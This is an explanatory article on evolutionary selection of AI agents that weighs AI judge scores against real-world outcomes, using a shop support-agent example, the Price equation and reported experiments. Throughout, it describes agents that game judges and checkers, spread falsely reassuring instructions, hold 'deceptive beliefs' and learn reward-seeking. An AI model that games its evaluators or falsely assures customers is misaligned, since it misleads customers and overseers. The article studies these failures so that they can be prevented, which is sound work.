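# Combining real-world outcomes with AI judge scores in evolutionary selection

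## Evolutionary selection, AI judges and real-world outcomes

Evolutionary selection is a way of improving AI systems. Developers start with a population of candidates, which may be programs, prompts, agents or whole models. They score each candidate, keep the better ones, make altered copies of those, and repeat the cycle over many generations. The selection signal is the number or rule they use to choose which candidates to copy.

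For many tasks, no program can compute a good selection signal, so developers use an AI judge, a language model that rates each candidate's work. Judges make mistakes, and a candidate that scores high because of a mistake gets copied like any other high scorer. One remedy is to base selection on both the judge's rating and measured real-world results, such as a sale or a software fix that stays in the code.

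### One generation of the loop

Suppose an online shop wants a better customer-support agent. The agent is a language model with written instructions and a few tools: it can look up an order, issue a refund or pass the customer to a member of staff. The shop keeps a population of 20 such agents, which run on the same model and differ only in their instructions. One generation goes like this:

1. Propose: a second language model takes an existing agent's instructions, reads some conversations that went badly, and writes a changed version.
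2. Score: each agent handles a batch of customer requests and receives a number for how well it did.
3. Select: a rule picks the agents that will have offspring.
4. Copy with variation: the chosen agents pass on their instructions, some unchanged and some with fresh edits from the second model, and the cycle starts again.

Biological mutations are random, but random changes to a computer program would usually stop it from running. Imbue's *LLM-based Evolution as a Universal Optimizer* explains that developers therefore have a language model suggest targeted edits. These edits don't have to be reliable, because an agent with a bad edit gets a low score and leaves few descendants. Agents inherit text, so a sentence that raised the parent's score will usually appear intact in the child's instructions.

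Researchers have already run experiments similar to this example. In *EvoSkill v2* (2026), the evolving agent works for a bank and talks to a simulated customer. The experimenters split 70 tasks into 19 for training, 20 for validation and 31 held out, and hid all information about the validation and held-out tasks from the model that writes the changes. *RSIHub* (2026) uses 97 banking tasks with a similar three-way split, but its methods propose only one child per generation, for at most ten generations. The tasks set aside serve as a held-out check, a test whose results are never used in selection.

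### Two selection rules

The simplest rule keeps a fixed top fraction of candidates. The shop ranks its 20 agents by score, makes parents of the best ten and discards the rest. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, kept the top half in this way and also carried the very best candidates over unchanged. The rule uses only rank, so the tenth-best agent becomes a parent just as surely as the best.

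The other common rule gives every agent some chance of being a parent, and a better chance the higher its score. Agent *i*, with score *s*ᵢ, is the parent of a given offspring with probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(β*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β*s*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole population. The constant β sets the selection strength. With three agents that score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the probabilities come out as follows:

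| β | Agent with 0.8 | Agent with 0.7 | Agent with 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 20 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

At β = 0 the scores have no effect, and every agent is equally likely to reproduce. As β grows, selection comes closer to copying only the agent with the highest score. The population improves faster at first, but it loses variety, and errors in the scores have more influence on which agents reproduce. The ratio of two agents' chances of reproducing is exp(β × the difference in their scores), so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change those chances.

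Working systems often blend the two rules. The evolutionary loop in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) first keeps the top 20% of candidates and then draws parents from that group in proportion to their scores. Imbue passes its scores through an S-shaped curve with a sharpness setting, typically between 5 and 20, that has roughly the same effect as β. In Imbue's system, even the weakest candidate has a small chance of producing offspring, which helps the search escape dead ends.

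### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model prompted with a description of good work. It reads a candidate's output, which for the shop is a conversation transcript, and returns a rating called the judge score (J). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, describes such judges as a widespread substitute for human annotators. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives the main reasons, which are that judges are cheaper and faster than people and that others can reproduce their results. Cost and speed matter in evolution because it requires many ratings. If the shop's 20 agents each handle 50 conversations in each of 30 generations, there are 30,000 transcripts to grade.

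Judges can also rate qualities that no program can test, such as whether the agent understood why the customer was upset or explained the returns policy clearly. Zhao and colleagues point out that well-known evolutionary systems, including Google's program-writing AlphaEvolve, are limited to problems where a program can compute the score. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises AlphaEvolve's users not to leave the scoring to a language model, but that advice is hard to follow in full for a support agent.

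AI judges have well-documented drawbacks. *LLMs-as-Judges* notes that their ratings change with the wording of the judge's prompt and that they may inherit biases from their training text. Zhao and colleagues warn that candidates in an evolving population may evolve to fit those biases without getting any better.

### Outcome measures

An outcome measure (O) is a recorded result of using the candidate. What the designers actually want is the candidate's true value (V). For the shop, that might be customers who have their problems solved at a reasonable cost and do not feel cheated. Nobody can observe V directly. The available measures lie at different distances from it, here roughly from the farthest to the nearest:

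| Measure | In the support example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test | The order database ends in the expected state | A rude or baffling conversation that ends correctly |
| Simulated user | A language model plays the customer and rates the exchange | The vagueness and impatience of real customers |
| Behaviour of real users | The customer leaves a good rating, or does not write again within 72 hours | Customers who give up, or who telephone instead |
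| Long-run result | The customer still shops there a year later | Which agent, if any, deserves the credit |

Only the last two rows contain real-world outcomes. Tests and simulators are stand-ins, and researchers who have compared them with real outcomes have found wide gaps.

τ-bench, a widely used customer-service benchmark, has a language model play the customer of an airline or a shop. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent passes a task if the database ends up identical to the one correct result and the agent's messages contain the required information, which a program checks by matching text. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who role-played the customers in the same 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, giving all their details at the start and seldom pushing back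 when the agent made an error, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. They also rated the service too highly, with GPT-5.1's overall scores exceeding the human ones by 18% of the scale. The pass-or-fail result of the database check was largely unrelated to how good people found the service. The people were paid participants following a script, so they too differed from customers with their own money at stake.

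Software shows the same kind of gap. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 code changes by AI agents. About half of the changes that passed the automated tests would not have been accepted into the project. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, as they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that projects had in fact adopted. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, so METR does not read the result as a limit on what agents can do. However, if evolutionary selection relied on those tests alone, changes that maintainers would reject could still receive full marks.

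Real user behaviour is closer to V but still needs interpretation. Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* describes what Fin, a commercial support agent, records. A "confirmed" resolution means that the customer replied with something like thanks. An "assumed" one means that the customer left without asking for a person or complaining. Fin also reports how many customers start a new conversation within 24, 48 or 72 hours, and a "deflection" rate that includes customers who left after reacting badly to the answer. Selecting on deflection would therefore produce quite different agents from selecting on confirmed resolutions.

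It is unclear how often these records are misleading. In the user forum post *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, evidueMaker (2026), who disclosed an interest in selling such audits, asked whether anyone had matched Fin's log to their email or telephone records. Nobody gave a rate, but one participant, whose company handles about 2,000 conversations a month, had found only a handful of false resolutions in a typical month. Another pointed out that a customer who is promised a refund can leave happy even if the refund never goes through. A simple automated check of the payment records would catch that failure, so the order of the table is only a tendency, and such a check can sometimes correct a real-world measure.

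### Noise and exploitable error

Every score is wrong to some degree. What matters for selection is whether a candidate can inherit the error.

Random errors in scores average out over many conversations because they don't consistently favour any agent. For example, an agent may draw an unusually easy batch of customers, or the judge may rate the same transcript 0.7 on one reading and 0.8 on the next. Mishler, in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, writes each score as the true score plus an error. The expected difference between two agents' average scores is then their true difference plus the difference between their average errors. If the judge's average error is the same for both agents, the better agent will have the higher average score, given enough conversations. Halving the gap between the agents roughly quadruples the number needed. Mishler tested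 this with 25 agents per task and 50 attempts per agent. On the word game Wordle, the evaluator's scores for single attempts by the same agent correlated at only 0.41 with real success, but its average scores for each agent correlated at 0.96 across agents. Averaging does not make every evaluator reliable, however. On a business-management task, the evaluator picked the better of two agents only 64% of the time.

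Suppose the line "always assure the customer that the matter is settled" is added to one agent's instructions. The judge, which is given only the transcript, scores the confident ending as good service and adds 0.1 to the rating. Rating more conversations would measure this error more precisely but would not remove it, and the agent's offspring inherit both the line and the extra 0.1. At β = 5, agents with the line leave about 1.65 times as many offspring as otherwise equal agents without it. In a large population, if edits neither add nor remove the line, it would spread from 1% of agents to about 60% in ten generations.

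Corruption of the selection signal is a gap between the signal and true value that selection can widen by favouring the candidates that benefit from it. The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the damage depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are, and that if they are common enough, raising the measure can lower the goal.

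The clearest experimental evidence on the two kinds of error comes from reinforcement learning, where a training algorithm adjusts a single model towards whatever earned it a reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic and deliberately damaged the program that checked the answers. When the checker made a moderate number of random errors, training took longer but reached about the same accuracy. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code and put an arbitrary number at the end. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that accuracy in this case was 0.6%, against 85.6% with an undamaged checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, since a model can say "Certainly" and still do the sum.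 When a trigger worked only half the time, the models did not learn to use it.

Gupta and Joshi find the same division across the wider literature, but add that random errors also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed. The figures may not hold for evolving populations, but the mechanism should, because in both settings behaviour that raises the score becomes more common, provided that some candidate happens to produce it and the gain is large enough.

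### Notation and the case for mixing

Two equations put this in compact form:

J = V + B + judge noise

O = V + outcome noise

Each letter stands for a property of one candidate, and all use the same scale. B is the exploitable judge error, the part of the judge score that comes from heritable features the judge wrongly rewards. In the shop example, it is the 0.1 for the soothing line. B is negative for a candidate with a habit the judge wrongly penalises. A judge that overrates every candidate equally adds a constant that does not affect selection. Earlier formal work, such as *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), puts the whole difference between goal and measure into a single term. Separating B from the noise is useful because only B passes from parent to offspring. The second equation is idealised because it leaves out exploitable error in the outcome measure, which candidates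 can also learn to game.

Mixing the two signals helps because they have different errors. The judge is precise and can score every conversation, but its scores contain B. The outcome measure contains much less of B, or none, but it is noisy, since a customer may write again because the parcel broke, or stay silent because they have given up. An agent that fools the judge with a soothing line gains nothing in the payment records if the refund never arrives, so its advantage shrinks once those records count towards selection. Adding a second AI judge would help less. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models shared so many mistakes that their votes carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones, and the panel did hardly better than its best member. A record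 of what customers did is less likely to share the judge's mistakes, though that depends on which record the shop picks. If a customer believes a false promise of a refund and leaves satisfied, the conversation would count as a success both in the judge's scores and in the log of resolved conversations.

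## How selection on judge scores spreads the judge's errors

In the support example, one soothing line added 0.1 to an agent's rating and spread from 1% of the population to about 60% in ten generations. The same arithmetic applies to any inherited feature, useful or harmful. Population geneticists worked it out, and their main tool is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970.

### The Price equation

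Let *z* be any trait that has a number. It could be an agent's true value V, its exploitable judge error B, the length of its replies, or simply 1 for agents with the soothing line and 0 for agents without it. Let *w* be an agent's relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by the population average. From one generation to the next, the average of *z* changes by

Δ*z̄* = cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

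The covariance is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more offspring. In the second term, Δ*z* is the difference between parent and offspring, and E is an average over all parents.

The derivation is short. In the version that Frank (2025) gives in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, agents of type *i* make up a share *q*ᵢ of the parents and *q*ᵢ′ = *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ of the offspring. The new average minus the old one is

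Σ *q*ᵢ′(*z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ) − Σ *q*ᵢ*z*ᵢ = Σ (*q*ᵢ′ − *q*ᵢ)*z*ᵢ + Σ *q*ᵢ′Δ*z*ᵢ

The first sum on the right equals Σ *q*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − 1)*z*ᵢ, which is the covariance of *w* and *z* because *w* averages 1. The second sum is the average edit, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. The derivation doesn't depend on how the agents reproduce, so the equation is exact for prompts and programs as well as for animals.

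The first term is the effect of selection and the second is the effect of editing. If the model that writes the edits tends to make instructions longer, length will rise through the second term even when length doesn't affect the judge's scores.

Agents with the soothing line leave 1.65 times as many offspring as other agents at β = 5. In one generation, selection raises the share of agents with the line by about 0.6 percentage points if that share starts at 1%, and by about 12 points if it starts at 50%. The bonus is the same in both cases, but selection changes a trait's share less when nearly every agent has the trait or nearly every agent lacks it, because there is little variation between agents.

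A trait can also spread without causing the high score. Agents inherit whole sets of instructions, so a harmful instruction will spread with a very good one in the same set.

### One round of selection on a judge's scores

If the shop keeps the top fifth of a large population and gives each of those agents the same number of offspring, the covariance is the average *z* of the kept agents minus the average *z* of all agents.

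How large is that difference? The kept agents' scores exceed the population average by *i* standard deviations, where *i* is a number that animal breeders call the selection intensity. For scores that follow a normal curve, *i* is 0.80 when the top half survives, 1.40 for the top fifth and 2.06 for the top twentieth. A straight line fitted to *z* against the score has the slope cov(score, *z*) / var(score). Multiplying this slope by the kept agents' lead in score, *i* × SD(score), gives their lead in *z*:

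Δ*z̄* = *i* × cov(score, *z*) / SD(score)

This formula relies on two assumptions that the Price equation does not require. The relation between *z* and the score must be linear on average, which is true if both are normally distributed, and edits must not change *z* on average. Under the exponential rule with selection strength β, the result simplifies to β × cov(score, *z*) when scores are normally distributed.

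Let the score be J = V + B + judge noise, where the three parts are independent and each has variance 1. J then has variance 3 and standard deviation 1.73, and its covariance with both V and B is 1. If the shop keeps the top fifth, V and B each rise by 1.40 / 1.73 = 0.81. The next generation scores 1.62 points higher, and half of that gain is judge error. The kept agents had scored 2.42 points above average, but the remaining 0.81 came from judge noise, which their offspring do not inherit.

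Changing one thing at a time shows which settings affect the split:

| Population and rule | Change in V | Change in B | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | +0.81 | +0.81 | +1.62 |
| More conversations per agent, noise variance 0.1 | +0.97 | +0.97 | +1.93 |
| Top twentieth kept instead of top fifth | +1.19 | +1.19 | +2.38 |
| Very noisy judge, noise variance 98 | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
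| B has variance 4 and covariance −1.5 with V | −0.40 | +2.02 | +1.62 |

Better averaging and stronger selection speed up both kinds of change by the same factor. The ratio of the two changes depends only on how V and B vary across the population.

In the last row, agents that are good at impressing the judge tend to be worse at the job, perhaps because they reassure the customer but never look up the order. True value falls, yet the average score rises by exactly as much as in the first row, so a developer who watches only the judge's scores could not tell the two populations apart.

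Very noisy judges may be the most common case in practice. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) tested seven evolution methods on six models, with over 10 million model calls. The methods produced helpful candidates, but selection distinguished them from harmful ones no better than chance. In such a system, judge error would spread slowly for the same reason that quality does.

### Later generations

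The response formula covers a single generation. Applying it again requires new variances and covariances, because selection has changed them. Among the kept agents, those with a low V needed a high B to be selected, so V and B are now negatively correlated, and both vary less. If the agents in the first example only made exact copies of themselves, a second round would raise V and B by roughly 0.48 each instead of 0.81. Edits add new variation, but neither equation gives the rate.

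Geneticists call this problem dynamic insufficiency. Karev explains in *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* that calculating the next covariance requires finer details of the distribution, which depend on still finer ones. One solution is to know the whole starting distribution. If each type's fitness is fixed and no new types appear, Karev shows that a type's share after *t* generations is proportional to its starting share times its fitness to the power *t*. The type with the highest fitness eventually takes over. When a judge is the only source of scores, that type is the agent with the largest V + B in the starting population, which may not be the one with the largest V. Edits to an evolving set of prompts break the second assumption by creating new types in every generation, so researchers use simulation instead.

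### A simulated population with true and apparent value

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates populations of models that each hold a fixed number of "beliefs". Every belief has a test signal and a true value, both numbers. Each test question activates a few of a model's beliefs at random, and the model's score is the average signal of those beliefs. Parents reproduce according to the exponential rule, and in the simplest version their offspring are exact copies. True value affects reproduction only through its correlation with the signal, so this models selection by a judge alone. Eicher ran each setting 50 times.

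As the correlation rose from 0 to 1, the final true value rose from −0.028 to 0.398, and the share of deceptive beliefs (those with a positive signal and a negative value) fell from 34.7% to zero. Final test scores stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43, so they were almost no help in identifying which populations had improved.

The response formula predicts both ends of this range. Signal and value have the same spread, so value should rise by the correlation times the gain in score, which is 0 at one end and about 0.4 at the other. Eicher also calls this conclusion relatively trivial, and it is best read as a check on the arithmetic. Stronger selection made these populations settle sooner but hardly changed where they settled, because without new variants there was soon no variation left to select from.

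A second version draws beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs have high signals and high value, deceptive ones have equally high signals but negative value, and neutral ones are low on both. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs at the start, 31.8% of beliefs were deceptive at the end. The real growth was less than threefold, because the 10% counts only members of the deceptive cluster, while the 31.8% counts every belief with a positive signal and negative value, including some from the neutral cluster. Benign and deceptive beliefs have the same signal on average, so selection cannot separate them, and both replace neutral beliefs.

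Adding random mutation raised final test scores much further, from 0.698 to 0.962 under the strongest selection. True value did not rise with them. With mutation, it was −0.058 under the weakest selection and −0.083 under the strongest.

Eicher then tried several remedies against a baseline:

| Change to the simulation | Test score | True value | Deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions updated to target common deceptive beliefs | No clear change | −0.060 | Not among the reported effects |
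| Evaluator whose signal tracks value better over time | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) | −4.4 points |
| Both of these plus mutation | No clear change | +0.122 | −8.7 points |

Only the combined version raised value and cut deception without lowering the test score. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three were necessary. The simulation also assumes a better evaluator by directly increasing the correlation. Real developers would need a way to achieve that increase, and outcome data are one possible source.

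The model assumes that each belief activates independently and that the beliefs' contributions add up, but lines in a prompt interact. For example, "Always assure the customer that the matter is settled" is harmless beside an instruction to confirm the refund first, and damaging without it. The value of a line, and whether selection makes it more or less common, can then change as other lines spread. Interactions might limit deception, if a trick works only when several lines occur together, or hide it, if each line looks innocent alone. Eicher's long-run percentages could therefore shift in either direction. The one-generation Price equation is unaffected because it uses the covariances at that moment.

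The simulation is also simplified in that it never removes a model for a belief, however bad, which probably makes it too pessimistic. A shop would withdraw an agent that insulted customers, whatever its rating. Eicher suggests that future work add penalties for such failures and a separate term for true value in the objective.

### Rare but very large errors

All of these examples assume errors of ordinary size. Suppose instead that one agent in 1,000 has found a trick that adds 10 points to its score, while V has a standard deviation of 1 and the judge makes no other errors. In a very large population, the result depends on how hard the shop selects:

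| Share of agents kept | Average V of the kept agents |
|---|---|
| Top 20% | 1.40 |
| Top 1% | 2.43 |
| Top 0.1% | About 0 |

Stricter selection finds better agents at first, but when only the top 0.1% are selected, all of them have the trick and are no better than average.

The damage can be temporary. Once all agents have the same trick, it adds the same amount to every score, and selection acts on V again. Recovery fails if the trick itself makes the agents worse or if another trick appears that raises scores even more.

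Extreme errors are rare in a heavy-tailed distribution, but their probability falls so slowly with size that even larger ones keep turning up. One huge error is therefore more likely than two moderately large contributions together. Suppose a candidate's score is 10. If its true value V and the error both follow a normal curve with variance 1, the most likely explanation is an even split, with 5 points from each. If V stays normal but large errors *x* have a probability density proportional to 1/*x*⁴, a true value of 0 with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split.

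*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) derives the consequences for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, hoping to limit the damage from a faulty reward. If the reward's error is heavy-tailed, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward despite this penalty while being no more useful than the original. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, the model keeps getting more useful as developers relax the penalty.

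The corresponding result for selection by a cut-off score requires the error to be independent of V and heavy-tailed, with a heavier tail than V. Under these conditions, the average V of the survivors returns to the population average as the cut-off rises. If V has the heavier tail, an extreme score usually marks an excellent candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem, under which true value can fall, requires a less favourable relation between goal and measure.

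AI judges may rarely meet these conditions. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme outputs of existing reward models and found tails consistent with light-tailed error. A judge that gives marks from 1 to 5 cannot make an unlimited error. But the rare trick in the table also works on a limited scale, as long as it raises a score by more than the differences between honest candidates. These differences shrink as a population approaches full marks.

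### Errors that let bad candidates survive

Selection also has to remove candidates, so it matters whether the judge is too lenient or too harsh. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which examines self-improving coding agents, describes a leniency bias in which judges give too much credit for tidy structure, conventional names and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the code runs. In one case the judge gave 4 out of 5 where a human gave 2. In another, the judge was too harsh and failed an agent for not flagging a stray punctuation mark.

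Some agents keep a library of "skills", which are instructions they have written for themselves and can reuse. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built Ratchet, a system in which the agent writes, looks up and retires its own skills. They cite an evaluation in which skills curated by people gave an improvement of 16.2 percentage points over having no skills, while skills written by language models gave none. They think the bottleneck is managing the library, which includes deleting skills with poor results.

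In a follow-up, *The Blind Curator*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to this deletion when an AI judge decides which results were poor. They deliberately corrupted the verdicts of a deterministic scoring program, first on report writing and then on code generation as a cross-check. Deletion still worked when the errors went in both directions, but when failures were passed as successes, it stopped above a sharp threshold in the error rate, and no amount of extra data restored it.

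A rule of the kind they studied shows why there is a threshold. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) surveys published retirement rules, including one from the same team that removes a skill if its net success is −0.10 or lower after 100 trials. If net success is the share of passes minus the share of failures, a skill that really succeeds in 20% of its uses has a net success of −0.60 and should be removed. But if the judge passes a third of all failures, the recorded success rate is 47% and the net success is −0.07, so the skill stays. More trials would make that estimate more precise but would not remove the judge's error.

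The rule keeps this skill if the judge's false-pass rate is above 31%, and above 45% it would keep even a skill that always fails. If the judge instead flips 31% of passes and 31% of failures, the recorded net success is −0.23, and the rule still removes the skill.

Judges sometimes make fewer mistakes. Wang and colleagues had a second model re-mark a sample of items near their decision threshold. The second model found no support for 9% of the first judge's full marks, or 15% if partly met criteria count as errors. Those rates are for single items rather than whole tasks, and no population had been selected on that judge's scores.

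In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, false passes lowered the quality of the agent's work only where they also deprived the process that writes new skills of input. Otherwise quality held steady, and no overall measure showed that skills were no longer being retired. Accurate grading alone wouldn't guarantee that the right skills are deleted. Wang and colleagues found that a published rule based on how much a skill improves results removed 57.5% of the skills for tasks that the model failed both with and without help. However, deleting the skills that the rule picked out caused no detectable loss on a separate benchmark, so a wrong deletion isn't always harmful.

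### The same accounting in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at each task, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely, so the attempts play a role similar to that of candidates in evolutionary selection. Frank derives a form of the Price equation that also describes updates to a single set of parameters.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related method called trait selection decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a behavioural trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The method is meant to replace qualitative arguments about why models learn unwanted behaviours with quantities that researchers can compare. The team tested it on several training pipelines.

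A separate toy model in *Physics of RL* covers one such trait, reward-seeking, which means reasoning about how to earn reward rather than simply behaving in ways that earn it. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate, but it still dominates if the training is varied enough.

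Something similar should happen in the shop. Refund requests are a tenth of the traffic, so an instruction that improves only those replies adds a tenth of its benefit to an agent's average score. The soothing line adds its 0.1 on every kind of request. Testing agents on a wider range of conversations would therefore favour the soothing line over more specialised improvements, unless some of those conversations expose it. The parallel has limits, because a training update that strengthens one behaviour can change many others, while an evolving agent passes on a text that people can read line by line. We should not expect rates measured in reinforcement learning to match those in a population of prompts.

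### Evolution with a judge alone

Zhao and colleagues argue the opposite in *Evolution without an Oracle*, that evolution can work well with only an AI judge. Their system first has a language model split the task into concrete yes-or-no questions. For example, "Is this chart good?" becomes "Is it a scatter plot?" and "Does it have a title?". A candidate's score is the share of questions the judge answers "yes", and the judge also writes comments that guide the next edit. The experiments used four candidates and three rounds of evolution. GPT-4.1-nano wrote the candidates and GPT-4o, a stronger model, judged them.

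| Benchmark | Comparison | Result after evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Software projects, requirements met | 39.9% for the best rival system | 61.9% |
| Hard instructions, all constraints met | 72% for a single attempt | 95% |
| Reasoning and language tasks, score from 1 to 5 | 4.28 for a single attempt | 4.90 |
| Charts, score from 0 to 100 | 46.2 for a single attempt | 59.9 |

The method should help because a narrow question leaves a judge less room to reward charm or polish, so B is likely to vary less between candidates. The written comments also mattered, since the chart score fell to 54.3 without them.

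The headline comparison for software overstates what evolution did. The best candidate in the starting population already met 48.5% of the requirements, so evolution added about 13 percentage points. The share of projects completed in full fell from 3.64% to 1.82%, or from two projects to one out of 55. That drop is far too small to prove anything, but it illustrates a weakness of checklists, since a candidate can meet more requirements without finishing more projects.

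Zhao and colleagues did not check quality independently of the judge. For the charts and the reasoning tasks, the published scores came from the judge agent, the same role that had guided selection. The charts had reference images, but the judge made the comparison. Selecting the candidates that a judge scores highest and then reporting that judge's scores will show progress even if only B has risen.

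The researchers tested the judge's stability and found that its repeated ratings agreed closely even after they had distorted the chart images, with a reliability of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. High agreement rules out large random errors, but a judge that is fooled by the same trick every time also gives consistent ratings. A capable judge should make fewer such mistakes. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) treats judge trustworthiness as a research question of its own.

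The experiment was also too short to settle the question. It ran for only three rounds, and keeping two candidates out of four gives a selection intensity of about 0.66, compared with 1.40 for keeping the top fifth of a large population. Judge error that takes thirty generations to build up would hardly have appeared. The results show that selection using a judge with a good checklist can improve candidates by the judge's own standards for a few rounds, which is useful where no other measure exists.

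Longer-running loops have given worse results when researchers checked them against outside evidence. In *False Frontiers*, Khamis (2026) studied search agents that train themselves. One part writes questions, another part, the solver, answers them, and the reward depends on the two agreeing. Over successive rounds the reward rose, while the correctness of the agreed answers, checked against the source documents, stagnated or fell. In the larger of two models, agreed answers that were wrong made up 8.8% of the total. Khamis then split the source documents into two groups, so that a solver trained on one group scored the questions written from the other. This cut the figure to 3.7%, and average performance on seven search benchmarks was at least 7.8 points higher than with the comparison methods.

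## Weighted sums and how the best weight is found

The most direct way to make outcomes count is to average them with the judge's ratings. The shop gives the outcome measure a share *w* of the score and the judge the rest:

F = *w*O + (1 − *w*)J

Here *w* is the outcome weight, a number between 0 and 1. (It is unrelated to the *w* in the Price equation, which stands for fitness.) Selection uses only the judge's score at *w* = 0 and only outcomes at *w* = 1. We can find how a given weight affects the population by replacing J with F in the response formula.

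### How the weight changes what spreads

Writing out both signals gives

F = V + (1 − *w*)B + (1 − *w*) × judge noise + *w* × outcome noise

Both signals include an agent's true value, so it counts in full at any weight. The judge's errors are multiplied by the judge's weight, so at *w* = 0.5 a soothing line that adds 0.1 to an agent's rating adds 0.05 to its combined score.

By the response formula, a trait changes in one generation by *i* × cov(F, trait) / SD(F), where *i* is the selection intensity. Suppose that V and B are independent of each other and of the noise. Then cov(F, V) is var(V) and cov(F, B) is (1 − *w*) × var(B). Dividing one change by the other removes *i* and SD(F):

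Δ*B̄* / Δ*V̄* = (1 − *w*) × var(B) / var(V)

This ratio doesn't depend on noise. Noise affects only SD(F), so noisy outcomes slow the growth of V and B by the same factor. For example, suppose *w* = 0.5, V, B and judge noise each have variance 1, and the shop keeps the top fifth of its agents. B then grows half as fast as V whether the outcome noise has variance 50 (V rises by 0.37 and B by 0.19) or 0.5 (V rises by 1.10 and B by 0.55).

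### The best weight for the next generation

Which weight raises V the most in one generation? Since cov(F, V) doesn't depend on *w*, the answer is the weight that makes SD(F) smallest. If the shop averages *n* outcomes for each agent, the variance of F is

var(V) + (1 − *w*)² × (var(B) + judge noise) + *w*² × outcome noise / *n*

where "noise" now stands for a variance. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives

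*w*\* = (var(B) + judge noise) / (var(B) + judge noise + outcome noise / *n*)

The weight on outcomes should therefore rise as outcome data accumulate. Suppose the variances of V, B and judge noise are still 1 and a single outcome has a noise variance of 50, which is an ordinary figure. If 80% of conversations end well on average, and the agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, luck in a single conversation has about 50 times the variance of the real differences between agents.

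| Outcomes per agent | Best weight *w*\* | Change in V | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (judge alone) | 0 | +0.81 | +0.81 |
| 1 | 0.04 | +0.82 | +0.79 |
| 25 | 0.50 | +0.99 | +0.49 |
| 100 | 0.80 | +1.18 | +0.24 |

With one outcome per agent, the best weight for the next generation leaves almost all the corruption in place, and B still grows 96% as fast as V. A team that correctly used the formula to add real-world data to its selection signal would still breed nearly the same agents as before.

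Var(B) and judge noise enter the formula in the same way. This is right for a single generation, since an agent picked for its B wastes a place among the parents just as much as one picked because of noise. Over several generations their effects differ, because offspring inherit B but not the noise.

In this example V and B are independent, so a population full of soothing lines is no worse at its job than one without them. But the shop's ratings would still overstate its progress. The independence is also unlikely to last, because selection makes V and B negatively correlated and new edits may raise the rating at the customer's expense.

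The shop can set the weight somewhat above *w*\* and lose little of the gain in V, because that gain changes slowly near its maximum. With 25 outcomes per agent, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the gain in V from 0.99 to 0.95 and the growth of B from 0.49 to 0.29. With one outcome per agent, the shop loses more of the gain in V for a similar reduction in the growth of B. Raising the weight from 0.04 to 0.2 lowers the gain in V from 0.82 to 0.68 and the growth of B from 0.79 to 0.54.

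Reinforcement learning offers some evidence that an intermediate weight can be best. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, trained a small maths model on two rewards, a check of the final answer and a learned model's score for the reasoning steps. They report the average accuracy on seven benchmarks:

| Weight on the checked answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (learned score alone) | 36.4% |
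| 0.2 | 36.0% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% |
| 0.8 | 39.5% |
| 1 (checked answer alone) | 37.4% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be chance. A checked answer is also a far less noisy signal than a customer's behaviour. *IterSynth* (2026), on AI search agents, reports a similar result when a multiple of an AI judge's score is added to an outcome reward. A multiple of 0.7 gave worse results than 0.5, probably because the agents had begun to optimise for the judge's marking scheme rather than the task.

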